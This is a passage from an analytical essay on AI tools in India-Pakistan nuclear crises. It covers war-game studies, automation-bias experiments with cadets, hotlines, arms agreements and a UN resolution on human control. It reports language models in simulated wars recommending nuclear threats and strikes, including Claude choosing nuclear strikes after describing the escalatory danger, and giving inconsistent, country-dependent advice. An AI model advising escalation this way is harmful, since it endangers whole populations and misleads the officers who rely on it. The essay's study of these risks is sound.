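| Reward for escalating | Territory, and eventually victory | None |
| Nuclear use | At least one side in 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |
| Nuclear threats | Threats of strategic attack in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
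| Backing down | No concessions | Gemini chose no escalation in 58% of answers |

The gap between 95% and 2% is partly a matter of counting. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, or about 31 decisions per game with both players included. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A model that almost never recommends using nuclear weapons in a single answer could therefore still use them in nearly half of such games. The rules, the scenarios and the players' reactions to each other would have to account for the rest.

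Neither study had human players or respondents, so neither can show whether people would have been more restrained. In older work from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

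### The same question with a different country

Jensen and colleagues found that the models' advice varied with the country in the prompt. When the models advised Pakistan, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 19.9% of answers on average, second only to North Korea at 31.1%. India had one of the three lowest rates. If both armies described the same situation to the same model, Pakistan would be more likely to receive advice to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

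The difference may not be an error, since the two countries have different policies on using nuclear weapons first, and the models sometimes cited such policies in their reasons. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling it a bias, because there is no neutral answer to compare it with. But an Indian analyst who used a model to predict Pakistan's next move might get a stereotype drawn from old strategy papers, presented as an assessment of current evidence.

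The answers were also inconsistent. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation, while an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Two officers who ask the same model the same question could therefore brief their commanders quite differently.

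Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. All the questions were in English, and prompts in Hindi or Urdu might change the advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. Newer versions of the models might also answer differently.

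### Who follows a machine that is wrong

Bad advice from a machine does no harm if people reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good reasons to doubt it. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people rely too much or too little on machine advice. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, which did not include India or Pakistan. They had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI program or a human analyst.

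People with the least experience with AI were slightly more inclined to reject it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most experience. A short introductory course for officers could therefore make over-reliance worse, although the experiment did not test training.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university.

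| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the better measure of automation bias because nobody can follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice is right. The estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused it, because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

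The last row is doubtful. Cadets received correct AI advice in about 260 of the easier trials. If they did as well as they had in practice, that advice contradicted their first answer only about 60 times. Even if they had been guessing, it would have contradicted them only about 130 times. Yet the study reports 229 rejections of correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer, so it is not good evidence that officers ignore nearly half of all correct warnings.

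The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as having undergone "extensive testing" (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the supposedly well-tested source was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a description they could not check, and an officer who hears that a system is 94% accurate is in a similar position.

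A good record can also increase reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the Indian program really was right 94% of the time, its users would have had little practice at noticing its errors.

### A duty officer at 08:15 on 10 May 2025

Imagine an officer at an Indian headquarters who receives a machine-written review of the past three hours at 08:15 on 10 May. The following summary is invented, but it uses the kind of information that the army says its tools combined:

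> Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Several missile units have left their usual positions. Confidence: high.

Reuters had reported the meeting at 08:00, so the first sentence would reflect a real report. Pakistan had been firing conventional missiles that night, so the second could easily be true too. But together, the two sentences would suggest that Pakistan was preparing for nuclear war. A review that began at 05:15 would also leave out India's strike on Nur Khan at about 02:39. The officer would probably know about the strike, but the summary would not link it to the meeting.

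The "high" confidence rating can also mislead. The program might be very confident about where the missile units were, but a reader could easily assume the rating also applied to what Pakistan intended.

| Question | What the research supports | What would be guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Would the officer believe the summary? | Cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, after looking at the aircraft themselves | The rate for an officer who has only the summary |
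| Would the confidence label matter? | Cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that a source was well tested | How serving Indian officers respond to such labels |
| Would the officer notice what was missing? | The cadet study did not test this | Any percentage |
| Would asking the software for options help? | Commercial models often change their answers when asked again | How the army's own models behave |
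| Would the summary affect a nuclear decision? | Nothing in these studies measures this | How many people would check it first, and whether they would object |

The 8% figure does not give the chance that the officer is misled. The cadets had seen the aircraft and given an answer before they received any advice, whereas the officer gets the machine's version first and cannot see the missile units or hear what Pakistan's leaders are saying. Both differences probably make reliance more likely, but the experiment does not show by how much. On the other hand, the officer has more than ten seconds and can telephone colleagues.

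The evidence suggests that some trained officers would accept a misleading summary, though most would probably not do so blindly, and that a reassuring label would make acceptance more likely. It does not support the claim that an officer who accepted the summary would recommend a nuclear alert. The officer could believe all of it and simply pass it on, and someone more senior would then receive the error under the officer's name.

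### How a good tool could calm a crisis

The same software could have produced a more useful summary for the officer without having to guess what Pakistan intended. The summary could have covered the whole night instead of three hours, placed the strike on Nur Khan before the announcement of the meeting, named Pakistan's military as the source, and stated whether Indian sensors had detected any movement at warhead stores.

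People also make mistakes that machines could prevent. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule that officers must always distrust the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

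Following the machine's advice can also reduce errors. Suppose an officer classifies 77 out of 100 objects correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and a program classifies 94 correctly. Following the program every time would cut the errors from 23 to 6. But the program must have achieved its 94% on the same kind of question. Its accuracy in locating guns is very little evidence of how well it can judge why Pakistan has called a meeting.

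Language models can sometimes describe the danger well. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose several nuclear strikes on the grounds that rivals would exploit any retreat. A model's warning about misperception could help an officer even if its recommendation was terrible, so a headquarters might do better to ask a model for possible explanations of events than for a course of action.

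Good tools could also give people more time to think. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit in which 20 people using Maven, a military AI system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If software can collate reports in minutes instead of hours, officers could use the time saved to question the reports.

Armies may prefer to use the time AI saves to strike sooner. ThePrint reports that AI shortened the Indian Army's "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The United States used Maven in the same way in its 2026 war with Iran. SIPRI warns that pressure to react faster can increase the risk of miscalculation. A faster Indian attack would also leave Pakistan less time to work out what India was doing.

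## Delay, outside checks and direct contact

When Indian aircraft bombed the ridge near Balakot before dawn on 26 February 2019, Pakistan's leaders did not know what the bombs had hit. According to Yusuf and Zeb, they made "an explicit decision to wait until daylight" before judging the damage. They had some reason to act sooner, because Pakistan already believed that one type of aircraft in the raid, presumably the Mirage 2000, could carry nuclear weapons, so its officers could have taken the raid for the start of an attempt to disarm Pakistan.

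No second wave came during the wait, and a disarming attack became less likely with each hour. In the morning people could walk up the ridge and find craters among the trees. Pakistan's leaders then decided to respond in daylight. In the plan that Yusuf and Zeb describe, Pakistani aircraft would lock on to five targets, photograph them and drop their weapons 500 yards away, to show that Pakistan could have destroyed the targets. The photographs mattered because an Indian officer on the ground could not have told a deliberate near miss from bad aim.

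This account comes from the Pakistani side and makes it look good. Minutes of the meetings or the air force's logs could confirm it. Waiting also carried fairly little risk, because the bombers had already gone home and, given the recessed posture, probably nobody had a nuclear missile ready to fire. Pakistan moved faster in 2025. It announced its own operation less than three hours after the first explosion at Nur Khan, and India says Pakistani missiles were in the air before that explosion.

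Faster automated analysis would probably shorten this kind of delay, but it would speed up alarming news more than reassuring news. A program could report within seconds that aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons had crossed the border. Confirming that their bombs had landed in a wood might still take hours, because a satellite has to pass over or someone has to go and look. Radar satellites, which work in the dark, would narrow the gap. Pakistan could also preserve the delay with a rule that a first classification can trigger precautions, but retaliation must wait for a damage report. The rule would need an exception for attacks still under way, or an enemy could exploit it by striking at dusk to delay the damage report.

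### Reassurance from Washington

According to Mike Pompeo, the United States spent several hours on the night of 27 February 2019 persuading India and Pakistan that neither was preparing nuclear weapons, though Pakistan may not have needed persuading.

An outsider can reassure a government where its enemy cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Indian analyst puts the chance of Pakistani nuclear preparations at 10%. A denial from Pakistan's army chief barely changes this, because he would deny it either way. If the United States would detect such preparations 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an honest American statement that it sees none lowers the chance to

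0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

The calculation depends on the Americans having their own evidence. If they were relying on a report India gave them, their view would add nothing.

Reassurance about intentions is less reliable than reassurance about things a satellite can see. In December 2001, after an attack on India's parliament, Secretary of State Colin Powell assured Pakistan that India would not attack. Yusuf and Zeb report that India planned a major commando raid across the Line of Control for January 2002 and later called it off. Powell turned out to be right, but Pakistan would have been unwise to rely on his assurance as evidence of what India was planning.

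The United States also has to be willing to step in, and in both crises it held back at first. In February 2019 the national security adviser, John Bolton, reportedly told his Indian counterpart that the United States supported India's right to defend itself. After the Balakot strike, American officials urged Pakistan not to retaliate, but Pakistan did so the next day without telling them. A mediator that seems to favour one side can therefore fail to learn what the other is planning.

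In April 2025 President Trump said of India and Pakistan, "They'll get it figured out one way or the other." Yusuf and Zeb think this may have encouraged India to use force. But Christopher Clary writes in his Stimson Center paper that most observers already expected an Indian attack, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio stayed in contact throughout. So even before the intelligence alarm of 9 May, the Trump administration was less detached than it appeared in public.

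Automated analysis could strengthen this safeguard by helping American analysts search images of warhead stores more quickly, but it would not speed up the diplomacy. About 18 hours passed between Vice-President Vance's call to Prime Minister Modi on 9 May and the ceasefire agreement, and the heaviest strikes of the crisis took place in between. If software lets both air forces find and hit more targets in 18 hours, mediators will have to stop a larger war in the same time. Reassurance would also lose much of its value if the American analysts' tools had taken in the same false reports as the tools used in Delhi and Islamabad.

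### Was the ceasefire bilateral?

President Trump announced the ceasefire after what he called "a long night of talks mediated by the United States", and Pakistan publicly thanked Washington. India says the two armies agreed to the ceasefire directly, at Pakistan's request. According to a press report that Clary cites, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told a parliamentary committee that Trump had played no role.

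Much of the disagreement is about which stage of the process to count. Clary's reconstruction goes roughly as follows:

1. Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and offered American help in starting "constructive talks" with India.
2. Munir, or Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar soon afterwards, apparently agreed to pursue a ceasefire.
3. Rubio passed this on to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who reportedly replied that any proposal had to come through the military channel.
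4. The two directors-general of military operations settled the terms by telephone.

The last step was bilateral, as India says, but the first three were not. Jaishankar's reported condition made the bilateral description possible by moving the formal request to a line with no American on it. The source for that condition is Shishir Gupta, a journalist close to the Modi government. Pakistan's officer first tried the hotline at 09:15, but the exact time of Rubio's call to Jaishankar is unknown. Call records from the three governments could confirm the order of the steps.

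India has political reasons to play down the American role, and Washington had equally good reasons to exaggerate it. Since 1972 India has insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally, though it has often accepted American help in ending a crisis.

Mediation also introduced errors. Yusuf and Zeb write that Rubio told each government that the other would stop fighting if it did. Clary suggests that Rubio may have presented the idea to Pakistan as an Indian proposal. That would have been defensible, since India had said publicly that it would not escalate if Pakistan held back. But it may help explain why each side says the other asked first. Rubio then announced that the two countries would hold talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", and India denied agreeing to either part. Clary compares the United States to an "imperfect telephone". The vagueness probably made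 it easier to stop fighting that day, but India may be warier of American messages next time.

### Calls that nobody took

During the 2019 crisis Prime Minister Imran Khan tried to speak to Modi. India refused and suggested that he send any urgent message through its high commissioner to Pakistan, Ajay Bisaria. This account comes from Bisaria, who thinks the Indian missile threat prompted the call. If he is right, India was directing Khan to an envoy who was then in Delhi.

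Refusing the call may have been a way of keeping up the pressure for the captured pilot's release, but it left Khan unable to ask Modi about the missiles or hear how he answered. Khan appealed to Modi on television instead, where he had to sound firm to Pakistanis and conciliatory to Indians in the same speech. Nicholas Wheeler, whom Yusuf and Zeb quote, asks what would have happened in the Cuban missile crisis if Kennedy or Khrushchev had behaved like this. Those two leaders answered each other's letters, though they did not speak by telephone either.

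The two countries could also communicate through their national security advisers. Pakistan reopened this dormant channel shortly before the fighting in 2025 by giving the post to its intelligence chief, Asim Malik. Civilian officials in Islamabad then said that the advisers were in contact. The military said that the two had not spoken directly but that messages might have passed between them through others.

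### The military operations hotline

A direct line connects the Indian and Pakistani directors-general of military operations at their army headquarters. Neither country used it during the 2001–02 standoff, and India did not use it in 2022 after accidentally launching a BrahMos missile into Pakistan.

India used direct military contact early in the May 2025 crisis. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director-general of military operations, told reporters on 11 May that he had contacted his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes of 7 May to explain why India had attacked what it called terrorist sites. Ghai said Pakistan brusquely rejected the approach and warned that a severe response was coming. India was able to tell Pakistan how it wanted the strikes interpreted, but it did not persuade Pakistan to leave them unanswered.

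On 10 May, four hours passed between Pakistan's first attempt to use the line and the first conversation. India says Ghai was in meetings, while Clary thinks the Indian government was probably deciding what he should say. Shortly after noon, Pakistan's foreign ministry repeated the request for a call through its mission in Delhi. The officers reached their agreement in a second call that afternoon.

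Gupta also reports a brief conversation at 10:38 about Pakistani fears of an imminent attack on Karachi port, although the timeline Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament does not include it. Indian television had falsely reported such an attack on the night of 8 May, and the Indian navy later said it had prepared one. If the conversation took place, Pakistan was using direct contact to check a threat it may have heard about as a rumour, a plan or both.

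The public record of 7 and 10 May does not fully support McClafferty's praise for the hotline's "consistent use throughout the crisis". She is more convincing about the hotline's limits. Each side fears that the other may use it to deceive them, and the officers can settle terms only after their political leaders have decided to stop fighting.

Automated analysis could change how people interpret silence on the telephone line. Four hours without an answer could mean that Ghai was busy, that Delhi was undecided or that India was about to attack again. A program that counted silence as a sign of hostility would have raised its estimate of danger while India was considering a ceasefire. Software could also make the line more useful by letting an officer send a missile's track and expected point of impact along with the apology after an accidental launch. The hoax caller of 2008 reached Pakistan's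 president without any AI, and a fixed line between known officers becomes more valuable as voices get easier to imitate.

### What the existing agreements cover

Three agreements between India and Pakistan deal with particular nuclear or missile dangers.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, attacks on nuclear installations | No action aimed at damaging them; a yearly exchange of their locations | Command headquarters, communication links and nearby airbases |
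| 2005, ballistic missile tests | At least three days' notice of a test launched from land or sea | Cruise missiles, missiles fired in combat and movements of launchers |
| 2007, nuclear weapon accidents | Immediate notice of an accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | Accidents with conventional missiles |

The 1988 agreement protects places that hold nuclear or significant radioactive material, so it almost certainly does not cover the SPD's offices. It probably covers a warhead store, because a warhead contains uranium or plutonium, but a government that wants to hide a store has good reason to leave it off the yearly list. The agreement bars actions "aimed" at damaging these places, so a missile meant for Sargodha airbase that strayed into the Kirana Hills would not clearly breach it.

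India had strong reasons not to scatter radioactive material near its own border, with or without a treaty, which weakens McClafferty's conclusion that the agreement prevented strikes on nuclear sites in May 2025. The two governments have at least kept exchanging lists through bad periods, including on 1 January 2002, when their armies were mobilised against each other.

Software could strengthen the 1988 agreement by checking every proposed target against the list in seconds. It could also undermine the agreement by finding weapon stores that Pakistan has not declared, since a planner who trusted the program might be tempted to attack them.

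### Notice of cruise missile tests

The 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Extending it to cruise missiles would fill an obvious gap, but it would not have helped much in these cases, because India fired at Nur Khan on purpose and no state gives three days' notice of an attack.

After India's accidental missile launch in 2022, senior Pakistani officers reportedly thought that an Indian test had gone astray. This explanation was wrong but reassuring. If India had been required to announce its cruise missile tests, the lack of an announcement would have counted against that explanation, and the missile would have looked more like an attack.

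A duty to report any missile launched by accident, whatever its warhead, would be more useful. India took two days to admit its accidental launch in 2022. A call in the first minute would have reached Pakistan while the missile was still in the air, although Pakistan would have had to believe it. Notice of tests would help less, but Pakistan could use it to match radar tracks to a known type of missile and improve its classification software.

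### Keeping command sites off target lists

India and Pakistan could promise not to attack each other's nuclear headquarters, but it would be difficult to agree on how much ground to include. A promise covering only the buildings would have allowed the strike on Nur Khan, which hit trucks and roofs more than a mile from the SPD's offices. A protected circle with a five-kilometre radius would have prohibited the strike, but it would also have put about 79 square kilometres of Rawalpindi off limits, including an airbase and probably the army's general headquarters. India would be unlikely to accept that, and Pakistan would have a reason to move more conventional forces into the circle.

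A narrower promise could cover the headquarters and its communication links, and commit each side to send a hotline message as soon as it struck anything nearby. The message of 7 May is a loose precedent. Such a message would help even if Pakistan did not fully trust India, because Pakistan could compare it with where the missiles had landed. Targeting software could apply the promise by automatically referring any target within a set distance of a listed headquarters to a senior officer for review.

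The political prospects are poor. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 India and Israel cast the only votes against a draft on regional control of conventional arms, which Pakistan and Belarus had put to a UN committee and 180 countries supported. The draft did not concern nuclear headquarters, and India has signed bilateral agreements with Pakistan before, but the vote suggests that a UN proposal from Pakistan would be a bad place to start.

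### Checking suspect footage together

A shared archive of video "fingerprints", short codes that software calculates from the pictures, could expose old footage within minutes. It would have matched the video said to show damage at Nur Khan to footage of Khartoum airport. Researchers who track false posts on the two sides already share data, so the governments would not have to build or run the archive. This safeguard would benefit more from faster software than any of the others would.

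New footage would be harder to check. Each army could say whether a video of its own general was real, but it would have an incentive to lie about a genuine one. Refusing to comment could also reveal the truth. If India denied every false report of a lost aircraft but didn't comment on a report that a Rafale had crashed, Pakistan would infer that the report was true.

Digital signatures would solve the smaller problem of proving who issued a statement. A ministry uses a secret key to add a code to each statement, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. Karachi port blames hackers for the false announcement of an Indian strike, and they could not have signed it without also stealing the key. But a signature does not show that a statement is true, so Pakistan's denial of its drone raids would still have carried a valid one.

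### Human control and the UN vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear weapons' command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

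The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India and Pakistan both abstained, according to RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Pakistan argued that the text ignored both the dangers from AI outside nuclear command systems and the differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. RSIS gives no explanation from India.

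Pakistan's first objection is a good one, because errors from software outside the nuclear command can still reach the people in it. But the votes are a poor guide to policy, because the United States voted against the resolution a year after it joined China in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. In December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference in New York. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that India, Pakistan and the other seven nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

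Requiring human control would not have changed anything known about 2019 or 2025, because people already made all the decisions. The resolution's preamble mentions misleading outputs and "shortened action and response windows", but it does not demand a minimum time for decisions or that leaders be able to see the reports behind a summary.

A national policy could require a second, independent source, an attempt to use the hotline, and a fixed wait before any order to move warheads if no missile is in flight. Leaders could still break such a rule under pressure, and a wait might leave weapons exposed if an attack really was coming. But India or Pakistan could adopt the policy without the other's agreement.
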